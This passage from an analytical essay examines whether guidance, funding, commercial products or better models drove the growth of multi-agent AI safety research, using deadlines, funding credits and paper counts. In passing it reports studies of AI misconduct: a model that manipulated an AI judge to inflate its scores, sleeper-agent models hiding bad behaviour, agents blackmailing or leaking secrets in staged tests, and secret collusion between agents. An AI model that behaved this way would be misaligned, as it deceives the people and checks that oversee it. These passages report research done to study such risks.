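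If a researcher rewrote an old project to win a grant, the funder caused the new label but not the research. The paper would seem to show that the funder's guidance had worked, especially if the researcher thanked the funder in it, even though almost the same experiment would have been run without the grant.

### Old skills and new problems

One reply is that MARL researchers who move into safety may be doing what the field needs. Agapiou and colleagues warn that programs trained together can overfit to each other, cooperating well with familiar partners but failing with unfamiliar ones. A company could have the same problem if it tests its agents only against copies of themselves before they meet other companies' agents. Someone who has spent years on Melting Pot would know to check for this. In research on collusion, Motwani and colleagues likewise cite earlier work in which simple learning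 programs came to collude without any explicit way to communicate.

Whether such a paper is relabeled depends on what its author would otherwise have done. If a MARL researcher who would have spent the year improving a game-playing program instead tests whether commercial agents fix prices, the result is an additional safety paper, even though the researcher, the mathematics and half the code are the same as before.

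This reply is convincing for individual papers, but it doesn't show how many such papers there are. Building a realistic test with language-model agents can take months, while changing a paper's introduction takes an afternoon, so we should expect at least some researchers to change only the introduction, particularly when reviewers and funders have started to look for the word "safety".

### New work under an old name

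Another reply is that much of the recent research has little connection with the older field. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) complain that much of the literature on groups of language models "appropriates the terminology" of multi-agent systems without engaging with the field's basic principles. Multi-agent systems is an older and broader field than MARL, and includes programs that follow handwritten rules and don't learn. Michael Wooldridge is a co-author of the paper, and Schmidt Sciences lists his work from 1995 among the intellectual roots of the joint call.

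La Malfa and colleagues find shortcomings in four areas: social behavior, the design of environments, communication, and the measurement of emergent behavior. In a presentation of the paper, they say that cooperation between language-model agents is often scripted, when it should come from abilities such as negotiating or reasoning about others' intentions. The agents also tend to take turns, whereas independent agents in the real world can act at any time. They worry that researchers will waste time on problems the older field has already dealt with.

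If La Malfa and colleagues are right, many of the papers are new research under an old name, which is close to the opposite of relabeling. People who don't know the older literature can't be continuing it. Some of their results may repeat what others found decades ago, in which case knowledge would have grown less than the number of papers, but the papers would still be new work by people who weren't previously in the field.

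This is a serious problem for the claim that most of the growth is MARL under a new label, but it is weaker evidence about safety papers in particular. La Malfa and colleagues mainly criticize systems that combine several language models, and they object to "much of" that literature without giving a percentage in their summary. Their criticism doesn't fit all safety research. Cobben and colleagues, for example, begin with a 1966 classification of two-player games. Newcomers could also be writing most of the papers on language models while MARL researchers relabel some of their own.

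### Other fields and the missing percentage

Relabeling happens in other fields too. When the United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, chemists and materials scientists who already worked at very small scales had an obvious reason to start calling their work nanotechnology. But the share of nanotechnology's growth that came from relabeling would be a poor guide to the share in multi-agent safety. Nanotechnology is defined largely by size, so old research could qualify without any change in its purpose. Safety research is defined by its purpose, which makes a false label easier to apply and harder to disprove.

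Broader counts of AI safety research have had the same problem. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarizes a study that grouped just over 15,000 papers into eight clusters related to AI safety. The study acknowledges that some of the papers under "reward learning" were about robotics and had nothing to do with deep learning, and that this category fitted the safety label less neatly. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which counts about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, likewise warns that its definition leaves room for interpretation and that its automated classifier produces some false positives. In both cases, the people doing the counting assigned the safety label, as happened with *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*.

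Nobody appears to have measured what share of multi-agent safety papers are relabeled. A reasonable start would be for two people to independently apply the design test to the 45 conference papers classified as multi-agent safety, with the dates removed. They could then compare each paper with what its authors published in the three years before it. If the share of papers that fail the test rose after 2024, and most of those that failed closely resembled their authors' earlier MARL work, relabeling would explain part of the growth.

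## Whether the recommendations came before the papers or followed the products

A paper can't be a response to a report or product that appeared after the paper was submitted, so comparing dates is an easy way to test the explanations. Some of the best-known guidance and products came too late to cause the early growth.

### Six submission deadlines

The relevant date for a conference paper is its submission deadline, which for ICLR 2025 was almost seven months before the conference opened. The table gives the deadlines from NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025*, the equivalent ICLR and ICML pages, and their 2026 successors. It also lists the latest major guidance and the latest major product that authors could have seen by each deadline.

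| Conference | Papers due | Latest guidance | Latest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | October 1, 2024 | Forecast that companies would neglect the subject (September 2024) | Agent frameworks such as AutoGen (2023) |
| ICML 2025 | January 30, 2025 | Cooperative AI Foundation's grant call for 2025 (December 2024) | Model Context Protocol (November 2024) |
| NeurIPS 2025 | May 15, 2025 | Foundation's report on multi-agent risks (February 2025) | Agent2Agent protocol (April 2025) |
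| ICLR 2026 | September 24, 2025 | The same report | Anthropic's multi-agent research system (June 2025) |
| ICML 2026 | January 28, 2026 | The same report | Moltbook (January 27, 2026) |
| NeurIPS 2026 | May 6, 2026 | The same report | Moltbook |

The Cooperative AI Foundation released its report on February 19, 2025, after submissions had closed for ICLR 2025 and ICML 2025, so the published report can't have prompted any paper at either conference. Researchers aiming for NeurIPS 2025 had 85 days to read it, run experiments and write them up. That is enough time for a simple test with commercial language models, but most projects take longer.

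The dates count against the products as a cause almost as much as they count against the recommendations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not exist when authors submitted their papers to ICLR 2025. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) was only a few weeks old at the NeurIPS 2025 deadline, and Moltbook opened one day before the ICML 2026 deadline. The multi-agent safety papers at ICLR 2025 must have had older causes, such as the language models of 2023 and 2024, the first agent frameworks, or the research agendas of 2020.

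The $10 million joint call of June 11, 2026 came after all six deadlines, so it can't have prompted or paid for any paper at these conferences in 2025 or 2026. The deadline for ICLR 2027 was September 25, 2026, and some applicants may have submitted preliminary work to that conference, but the funders did not expect to choose the winners until the autumn. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives January 22, 2027 as the next ICML deadline. A team that won a grant in October would have about three months to produce a paper for it.

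The foundation's own grants are slow too. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025* lists January 18, 2025 as the deadline for first-stage applications, and in *Research Grants 2025* the Cooperative AI Foundation promised final decisions by May. Winners could start up to a year after the deadline and take two years, so some of these projects may run until January 2028. The money came too late for the 2025 conferences and only about four months before the ICLR 2026 submission deadline. Any effect of the foundation's funding on papers from 2025 must therefore come from earlier grants.

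### Early drafts and late resubmissions

Some people knew what the February 2025 report would contain long before it came out. Hammond and colleagues held preliminary discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, and several of the report's case studies came from a hackathon that year. The researchers also presented early versions to several audiences, including a NeurIPS workshop on multi-agent security in December 2023 and MATS, a training program for safety researchers. Anyone who heard the NeurIPS talk had more than nine months to prepare a paper for ICLR 2025.

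Resubmission creates the opposite problem, because a paper may be much older than its deadline suggests. NeurIPS sent out its 2025 decisions on September 18, six days before the ICLR 2026 paper deadline. Authors could send rejected papers to ICLR almost unchanged, so some papers in the ICLR 2026 program probably date from the spring of 2025 or earlier. A deadline is the last day something could have influenced a submission, but it doesn't show when the authors chose their subject.

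### Why coming first is not enough

Suppose a team submitted a paper on collusion to NeurIPS in May 2025, three months after the foundation called for such research in its report. If the project took nine months, the team started it in August 2024, six months before the report. The paper might still cite the report, because teams had until October 23 to deliver final versions of accepted papers and could add a reference and a sentence about multi-agent risk before then. The citation would show that the team knew of the report by October, but not that the report had influenced its choice of subject.

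Guidance also tends to describe what its authors already do. Sumeet Motwani and Christian Schroeder de Witt, who co-wrote *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, also worked on the security section of the foundation's report, which cites their paper as evidence that agents can communicate secretly. If they published another paper on collusion in 2026, it would follow the report's advice, but they would have had little need for that advice to write it.

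Funders may also back a subject because they see it growing. A funding call would then come shortly before a jump in papers that would have happened anyway. The 2026 call could be an example, since agents had already been one of the most popular subjects in machine learning for more than a year.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's experience in 2024 suggests that offering money wasn't enough to create the research. According to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, the foundation held four rounds of applications and funded three proposals, spending less than half of its grant budget. A large majority of the proposals were out of scope, and it accepted none without conditions or revisions. The first cooperative AI agenda was four years old by then. If guidance had already built a large community, the foundation should have had more good proposals to choose from.

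The Cooperative AI Foundation mainly blamed its own communication. It had deliberately kept the scope broad and done little outreach, so it wrote a more specific call for 2025 and gave the best applicants feedback before they submitted final versions. By July 2025, it had made at least four grants that year, more than in all of 2024. Clearer guidance might explain the increase, but commercial agents had also improved in the meantime, and applicants had more to propose.

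### What prompted the guidance

The funders' stated reasons suggest that they were responding to products. The summary of the February 2025 report refers to the "imminent deployment of many instances of these agents". The 2026 call from Schmidt Sciences and its partners starts from the observation that "AI agents are increasingly being deployed in multi-agent settings".

The first of these statements is a forecast. Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still rare, and said this was one reason researchers had neglected the risks. By June 2026, Schmidt Sciences treated teams of agents as an established use of AI, at least when they had a single principal. Google DeepMind was still expecting millions of interacting agents to arrive "soon" at that point.

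Funders' stated reasons are weak evidence of what moved them, because anyone asking for research has to explain why it is urgent, and deployment is the obvious explanation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced the 2025 report, described AI systems that act on their own as increasingly deployed. In September 2026, its *New Memo* used almost the same words about agents, even though companies had released many agents in the 19 months between the two. The phrase therefore seems to be partly a customary opening.

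The history of the 2025 report is better evidence. Hammond and colleagues cite two of Anthropic's 2024 releases, MCP and a model that can operate a computer. But they began work on the report in 2023, so these products can't be why they started it.

Better language models may well have been part of the reason. The report's new experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all of which were available in 2023. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small version of Llama 2 on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then asked it to write movie reviews that would get the highest possible score on a scale from 0 to 10. When the instructions named another language model as the judge, the model tried to manipulate the judge in about 4% of cases, and got scores of 1,000. When they named a human judge, it never tried. The experiment required a model that could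 use information from its training documents, but not an agent product.

The Cooperative AI Foundation was already making a similar point before MCP came out. In September 2024, its *Cooperative AI and Governance* attributed new problems of cooperation to rapid progress in AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. This explanation depends on what models could do, whether or not anyone was selling them as agents.

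### Three causal patterns

The dates fit at least three causal explanations, and each implies something different about what would have happened without the guidance.

In the first case, companies start selling agents, which leads funders to notice a danger and issue guidance that persuades researchers to study it. The resulting papers would not exist without the guidance, so the funders deserve credit even though they were reacting to products. Schmidt Sciences makes this kind of claim when it predicts that market forces will solve some multi-agent problems while others "fall through the gaps". Less would have been lost without the guidance, though, if another funder had reacted to the same products a few months later.

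In the second pattern, better models lead separately to the products, the guidance and the papers. Companies can sell agents because the models are good enough, funders worry about agents for the same reason, and researchers now have something worth testing. The guidance might still come before the papers, since announcing a priority can take less time than finishing a study, but researchers would have written just as many papers without it.

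In the third pattern, guidance influences research independently of products. Funders and researchers argue from theory that interacting agents will be dangerous, and others take up the subject because they find the argument convincing or because there is money for it. As in the first pattern, these papers would not have been written without the guidance, but here the guidance would have appeared and prompted research even if no company had sold an agent.

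Different papers can follow different patterns. The foundation tries to avoid the second pattern because it doesn't want to pay for work that would probably happen soon without its support. *Research Grants 2025* lists commercially valuable research as an example of work the foundation is unlikely to fund. But the foundation admits that it's often hard to judge whether work would happen anyway, and even if it avoids research with an obvious commercial use, it could still fund a professor who would have found money elsewhere.

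### The agendas that preceded the products

The best evidence for the third pattern is how early the guidance began. David Manheim described several ways for multi-agent systems to fail in 2019. In 2020, Jesse Clifton published an agenda on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI, and Dafoe and colleagues published one on cooperative AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation then started with a grant of $15 million, according to the EA Forum. All of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so commercial language-model agents can't have prompted it.

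Clifton also helped organize the 2025 report, and Dafoe discussed it with its authors while they were writing it. People who had worried about interacting AI systems since 2020 would probably have published something similar even if Anthropic had never released MCP, though perhaps fewer people would have read it.

This early guidance doesn't easily explain why the growth came after 2024. The basic argument for studying interacting agents had been available since 2020 and changed much less than the models did. Some of the ideas are far older, and Schmidt Sciences traces the roots of its call to Marvin Minsky's work in 1986. If the argument alone had been enough to cause the growth, it should have started sooner.

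The recommendations may have taken years to have an effect. A student who read the 2020 agenda at the start of a doctorate might be finishing the degree in 2025, and the foundation's summer schools and grants could have added more such researchers. The shortage of good proposals in 2024 is evidence against there being many of them, but researchers can write papers without applying to the foundation.

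It seems more likely that the early guidance prepared a fairly small group, and that better models then gave that group and many newcomers something to test. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* may have needed both the foundation's grant to the Oxford group and GPT-4. For papers like this one, the guidance came well before the products but wasn't enough by itself.

### What monthly counts could show

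Three conference deadlines a year are too few to separate these patterns, but researchers can post preprints at any time. An arXiv identifier begins with the year and month of the first version, so a paper whose identifier starts with 2502 was first posted in February 2025.

Several existing collections could supply the dates. Hugging Face hosts a dataset of accepted ICML papers that includes arXiv identifiers where available. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* records only the year of each paper, but most of its papers are on arXiv, so anyone could look up their months there. *The Guardrail* collects and labels new arXiv papers every day, and its code is public, so somebody could run it on earlier years. Weekly figures would be too erratic, since *The Guardrail* reviewed 732 papers in the week ending March 1, 2026, and 1,075 in the next.

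Nobody appears to have published monthly counts of multi-agent safety papers. The three patterns would produce different counts relative to safety research and agent research as a whole.

| Pattern | Papers without the guidance | Expected monthly counts |
|---|---|---|
| Products prompt guidance, which prompts papers | Fewer | Little growth after a product launch until guidance follows |
| Better models prompt all three | About the same | Growth in step with agent research, with no extra rise after guidance |
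| Guidance acts independently | Fewer | Extra growth after guidance, even without a relevant new product or model |

The total number of preprints probably wouldn't settle the matter, because the foundation's report and A2A came out only about two months apart, and the time researchers need to finish a paper varies by much more than that. Dividing the preprints by subject would help. The report recommended research on how agents make promises and threats, which no major product had yet made urgent in practice, while MCP and A2A gave security researchers specific protocols to attack. Guidance would be a good explanation if preprints on promises and threats started to grow faster than agent research overall in late 2025, but products would be a better one if only work on the protocols did.

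Even a careful count could miss a small effect of guidance, because there are few multi-agent safety papers. One search found 3,813 safety preprints for 2025. If 1.9% of them were about multi-agent safety, the same share as among safety papers at the three conferences, there would be about 74, or six a month. A few months of data before and after the guidance would be enough to distinguish a doubling to 12 a month from chance, but detecting an increase of a fifth would take about three years of data on each side, even if the papers were independent of each other and nothing else changed.

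## Who paid for the papers and whether other recommended areas grew too

Papers usually name their funders. If funders caused the growth in multi-agent safety, papers on the subject should credit those funders unusually often. Funders and research guides also recommended other neglected subjects, which should have grown too if recommendations were enough to cause growth.

### Credits in the conference papers

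The 2026 conference classification searched the safety papers for ties to the people who promote safety research. It compiled a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders, and looked for those names in each paper's first page and acknowledgments. A language model then classified each match as an author's employer, a funding credit or similar thanks, or a passing mention.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to something on the list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or 16%. The number of papers with a tie grew thirtyfold, while the number without one grew about 200-fold, from 4 to 804. Without those 150 papers, the two 2026 conferences would still have accepted more safety papers than all three conferences did in 2025.

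The creators estimate that they missed about 10% of ties to organizations, because a paper may thank a mentor only deep in an appendix. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. But the share overstates what outside funders paid for, because the list of organizations includes AI companies. Google DeepMind employees appear on 107 of the safety papers from all years, OpenAI employees on 74 and Anthropic employees on 51.

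Philanthropic funders appear much less often. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, about 5% of the total, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with 10 and the Future of Life Institute with 8.

These figures cover safety research as a whole. The creators haven't published a breakdown for the 45 multi-agent papers or a figure for the Cooperative AI Foundation, but they say that Open Philanthropy has about ten times as many credits as any other philanthropic funder. If the foundation was on their list, their totals imply that it can't have had many more than 10 credits. Even if all of those were in multi-agent papers, about three quarters of the 45 would not credit the foundation. If it wasn't on the list, the totals can't be used to estimate its credits.

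Nobody has yet counted how many of the 45 multi-agent papers have ties, but anyone could, because the project's public files record each paper's subject and ties. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with retrievable text have at least one tie. At that rate, 12 of the multi-agent papers would have one, and chance alone would produce 18 or more about 3% of the time. But the rate has fallen over the years, and the 2026 rate would give only 7, so a fair test would compare each multi-agent paper with other safety papers from the same year.

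It would also matter which funder was credited. An acknowledgment of Open Philanthropy in a multi-agent paper is little evidence about the effect of advice to study interacting agents, because Open Philanthropy's 2025 call had no research area with that title.

### What credits miss and what they exaggerate

Funding credits understate a funder's influence because a funder can influence research without paying for it. Suppose a doctoral student reads the report by Hammond and colleagues, chooses collusion as a thesis topic and runs the experiments with university money. The Cooperative AI Foundation would have changed what the student worked on, but the student would have no reason to credit it in the paper. The same would be true if two researchers met at the foundation's retreat and later wrote a paper together.

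A search for names can also miss grants. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so searching only for the old name would miss some of its most recent grantees.

Credits can also overstate influence, because researchers might have done the work anyway. A curator of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalog of research on the safety of transformative AI, asked a similar question about papers by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. The curator thought one no longer belonged in the catalog, because it would probably have existed even if nobody had been motivated by the safety of such systems.

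That test is about motives. Judging a funder's influence requires the stricter test of whether the paper would exist if this funder had rejected the application. A researcher who cares deeply about collusion between agents might have written the same paper on a university salary or with another funder's money.

*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) shows one way to answer this. It studied funding calls in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated NIH budget limits. He did this to separate the effect of the grant from the quality of the applicant.

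Applicants who won grants published more than those who didn't, and their papers matched the call more closely. So targeted grants produce research that would not otherwise exist, at least in medicine. But both effects faded after four or five years.

The Cooperative AI Foundation could do something similar with its fellowship. In 2024 it rejected 134 applicants, some of whom must have come close to winning. If the near misses published as much multi-agent safety research as the fellows did, the fellowship would have had little effect on the number of papers. But with only 16 fellows a year, the foundation would need several years of applicants to detect a small or moderate difference.

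### Whether the other neglected subjects grew

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* named three subjects that might progress slowly without outside help: multi-agent safety, model organisms of misalignment, and safety by design. Model organisms of misalignment are AI systems that researchers deliberately build to show a dangerous trait such as deception, much as biologists study a disease in mice. Safety by design is the search for kinds of AI that are safer from the start than today's neural networks, for example because their developers can prove that certain failures are very unlikely.

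| Subject | Advice or money behind it | Conference papers, 2019 to 2026 | Problem with the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent safety | 2024 gap analysis, Cooperative AI Foundation | 45 | Small enough for a few errors to matter |
| Model organisms | 2024 gap analysis | 5 | Much of the work appears outside conferences |
| Safety by design | 2024 gap analysis, £59 million from ARIA | 27 on agent foundations, one branch of it | No category for the rest |
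| AI control | Anthropic's list, Open Philanthropy | 9 | Much of the work appears outside conferences |
| Robustness, red-teaming and safeguards | Anthropic's list (robustness), commercial demand | 783 | Includes much work that isn't about agents |

The same gap analysis recommended both multi-agent safety and model organisms, but multi-agent safety has nine times as many conference papers. Judged by those papers alone, the recommendation seems to have failed for model organisms.

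The work published elsewhere gives a different impression. It includes some of the best-known safety results since the start of 2024, such as *Sleeper Agents*, in which Anthropic and its collaborators trained models to hide bad behavior and found that safety training didn't remove it. Arb Research lists further examples from 2025, including Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, in which models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets in staged scenarios, and another Anthropic project that tested lie detectors on a collection of dishonest models.

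The classification may also have divided papers on this subject between two categories, since a paper about a model trained to deceive could have gone under scheming and deception, which has 34 papers. The two categories together have 39 papers, close to the 45 on multi-agent safety.

Research on model organisms therefore probably grew, although nobody appears to have published yearly preprint counts that would show by how much. The genealogy dataset includes six events on the subject from 2024 to mid-2026, but its author warns that event counts partly reflect how thoroughly each period was searched.

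Even if research on model organisms grew, so that two of the three recommended subjects took off, this may not do much to support the guidance explanation. AI companies did much of the work themselves, which the gap analysis gave little reason to expect. The gap analysis said that demonstrations of deceptive AI could alarm the public and encourage regulation. A company that had shown how its product could be unsafe might also be more likely to lose a negligence case. Anthropic published such demonstrations despite these risks.

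The most likely reason is that people at the company thought the research was important. The three researchers had left companies' values out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect research priorities.

This weakens the argument that, because companies have little incentive to work on multi-agent safety, funders probably caused its growth. Company researchers took up another subject despite weak incentives because they cared about it, and Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's work on interacting agents could have started the same way.

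Safety by design is a better test of whether funding makes a research area grow. When the gap analysis came out, ARIA had already committed £59 million to a program called Safeguarded AI, more than it later gave its Scaling Trust program. The three researchers expected the Safeguarded AI money to bring a lot of attention to safety by design even if companies ignored it.

There is no sign of a boom in conference papers on safety by design. The classification has no category for it, but the nearest one, agent foundations, has 27 papers in eight years. One of the main supporters of agent foundations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved away from the subject in 2024 because it doubted that significant results would come in time.

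This is moderate evidence that a recommendation and a large budget aren't enough to produce many papers quickly. It isn't stronger because ARIA's grantees may publish in mathematics or programming-language journals rather than at the conferences, and research on proofs can take years.

Difficulty probably explains much of why multi-agent safety research grew and research on alternatives to neural networks didn't. Commercial models made many multi-agent experiments easy, but nothing comparable makes it easy to invent an alternative to neural networks. If so, better models caused much of the growth in multi-agent safety research.

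### A subject that customers pay for

Agent security is a useful comparison because companies have an obvious reason to buy it. A business that lets an agent read its email needs to know that a stranger's message can't take control of the agent.

Investors fund companies that they expect to find customers, so venture capital gives some idea of the demand for AI security in general. The genealogy dataset records about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups, of which about $218 million went to four security companies, Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, then bought Protect AI for $634.5 million.

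The closest conference categories are adversarial robustness (298 papers), red-teaming (286) and safeguards (199). Together they make up a third of all safety papers and outnumber multi-agent safety papers 17 to 1. This fits the commercial explanation but isn't clear evidence for it, because adversarial robustness was already the largest safety subject from 2020 to 2022, before companies sold language-model agents. Researchers also had plenty of guidance on it, as one of the six main categories in Anthropic's 2025 recommendations.

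A better comparison would count only the papers published each year about attacks on agents that use tools, but no such count appears to exist. If multi-agent safety grew faster than research on such attacks despite having fewer customers, funders' advice would explain its growth much better than commercial demand would.

### Interpretability's million dollars

Interpretability is the clearest case of a subject growing without many grants of its own. The genealogy dataset lists 79 grants of specific sums to specific recipients, worth $763.6 million in total. Only $1.04 million of that went to interpretability, yet the number of interpretability papers in the dataset's arXiv search rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025.

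The dataset's author compares each subject's papers with the number its grants would predict:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{papers on the subject}}{\text{average papers per dollar} \times \text{dollars for the subject}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a subject's share of the papers equals its share of the money. Interpretability's ratio is about 37. Scalable oversight, agent foundations and governance have ratios below 1, so their shares of the money are larger than their shares of the papers.

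The $1.04 million comes to about $875 for each of the 1,189 papers from 2021 to 2025, which is less than a researcher's weekly salary at many universities. Most of the money for the research must have come from other funders, and the dataset leaves most of them out.

Company payrolls are probably the biggest omission, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have interpretability teams. The startup Goodfire raised $50 million for interpretability, but the author counts venture capital separately from grants. Another $326.1 million of grants went to field-building, including fellowships, and some fellows surely studied interpretability. A further $83.6 million has no specific subject, mainly because it funded several kinds of safety research at once.

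A ratio of 37 therefore mostly shows how little interpretability funding was labeled as such. Still, a subject can grow quickly without many dedicated grants. The gap analysis suggests that academics in particular took up interpretability because they can study smaller models, which they can afford, and because the results make good papers. Many experiments on interacting agents can also use smaller, affordable models and produce good papers.

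By contrast, evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, had no itemized grants before 2024 and have since received about $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025. The conference classification has only 55 papers on evaluations of dangerous capabilities. But about two thirds of the money is for government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union, which do other work besides writing conference papers. Some of it is also budgeted over several years rather than already spent.

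The dataset can't be used to compare funding with papers for multi-agent safety, because it counts no funding for the subject from the two funders that did most to promote it. The Cooperative AI Foundation isn't among the funders whose grants make up the full $763.6 million, and ARIA is included only for Safeguarded AI. Any ratio calculated from the subject's total would make the papers seem to have needed almost no funding.

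### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The foundation's grants are small, so their effect depends on how easily researchers change subject. Myers's main study, *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), suggests that getting them to change takes a lot of money. Myers looked at which scientists applied to the NIH's targeted calls. To measure how far each scientist would have to move from their earlier work, Myers used an algorithm to compare the text of the call with the scientist's publications. Myers could then estimate how much extra money made up for a longer move.

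According to an abstract of the working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a move of one standard deviation costs a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers imagines a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and could next work on a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, or a new way to track genetic changes in viruses. Each project is about one standard deviation further from the Zika trial than the one before, and all three would still be recognizably virology.

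A scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change research direction by 30%, a shift Myers found to be common. The money on offer mattered much less than how well the topic fitted the scientist. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the best-matched 1% of scientists had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

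The Cooperative AI Foundation's 12 listed grants averaged about $260,000. The largest awards in the 2026 joint call are $1 million, a quarter of Myers's figure, and applicants can't count on winning one. If AI researchers were as reluctant to change subjects as medical scientists are, grants of this size would persuade almost none of them to take up a distant subject.

AI researchers are probably easier to move to a new topic than biomedical scientists. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas somebody who already works with language models can start studying groups of them for the price of running the models. The NIH also tends to use targeted calls for subjects that scientists have neglected, according to its staff, so Myers may have measured how much money it takes to draw scientists to unpopular topics, while agents were already popular. But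 researchers who change topics still give up hard-won expertise, even if the new experiments are cheap.

Research on the "pivot penalty" suggests that this loss is real. Across millions of publications and patents, the impact of new work fell steeply the further scientists and inventors moved from their earlier work. A vision researcher who switches to collusion between agents should therefore expect the first paper to have less impact than another vision paper would have had. A grant may pay for the experiments but won't make up for the lost impact, though the popularity of the field might if papers on agents attract enough extra citations.

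Small grants should work best on researchers whose work is already close to the topic. For multi-agent safety, these are mostly game theorists, economists and multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) researchers, who are also the most likely to have done similar work without a grant. The foundation's experience in 2024, when a large majority of proposals were out of scope, is consistent with this. Many applicants may have proposed research they already wanted to do.

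Students are the other promising group. Myers studied scientists who already had publications, while a new doctoral student has little expertise to give up. A $7,000 fellowship or a week at a summer school could plausibly influence a student's choice of thesis topic, though the same money would matter little to a professor. The influence might also last longer than the four or five years Myers found, because people often build a career on their thesis.

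Small grants to people already close to the subject aren't necessarily wasted either. Myers found that targeted calls attracted scientists who were more productive, and their extra output might be worth more than the added cost of targeting. A MARL researcher with a grant could produce several good papers on collusion in the time a newcomer needs to learn the basics. But some of those papers would replace others the researcher would have written, so the grant would add more to the number of multi-agent safety papers than to research as a whole.

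Knowing what the people who wrote the 45 conference papers worked on before would help distinguish these explanations. If most came from distant fields, small grants are an unlikely cause, and better models or the popularity of agents are more likely. If most were students or came from game theory and MARL, grants could have made a difference, although the established researchers may just as well have relabeled work they were already doing.
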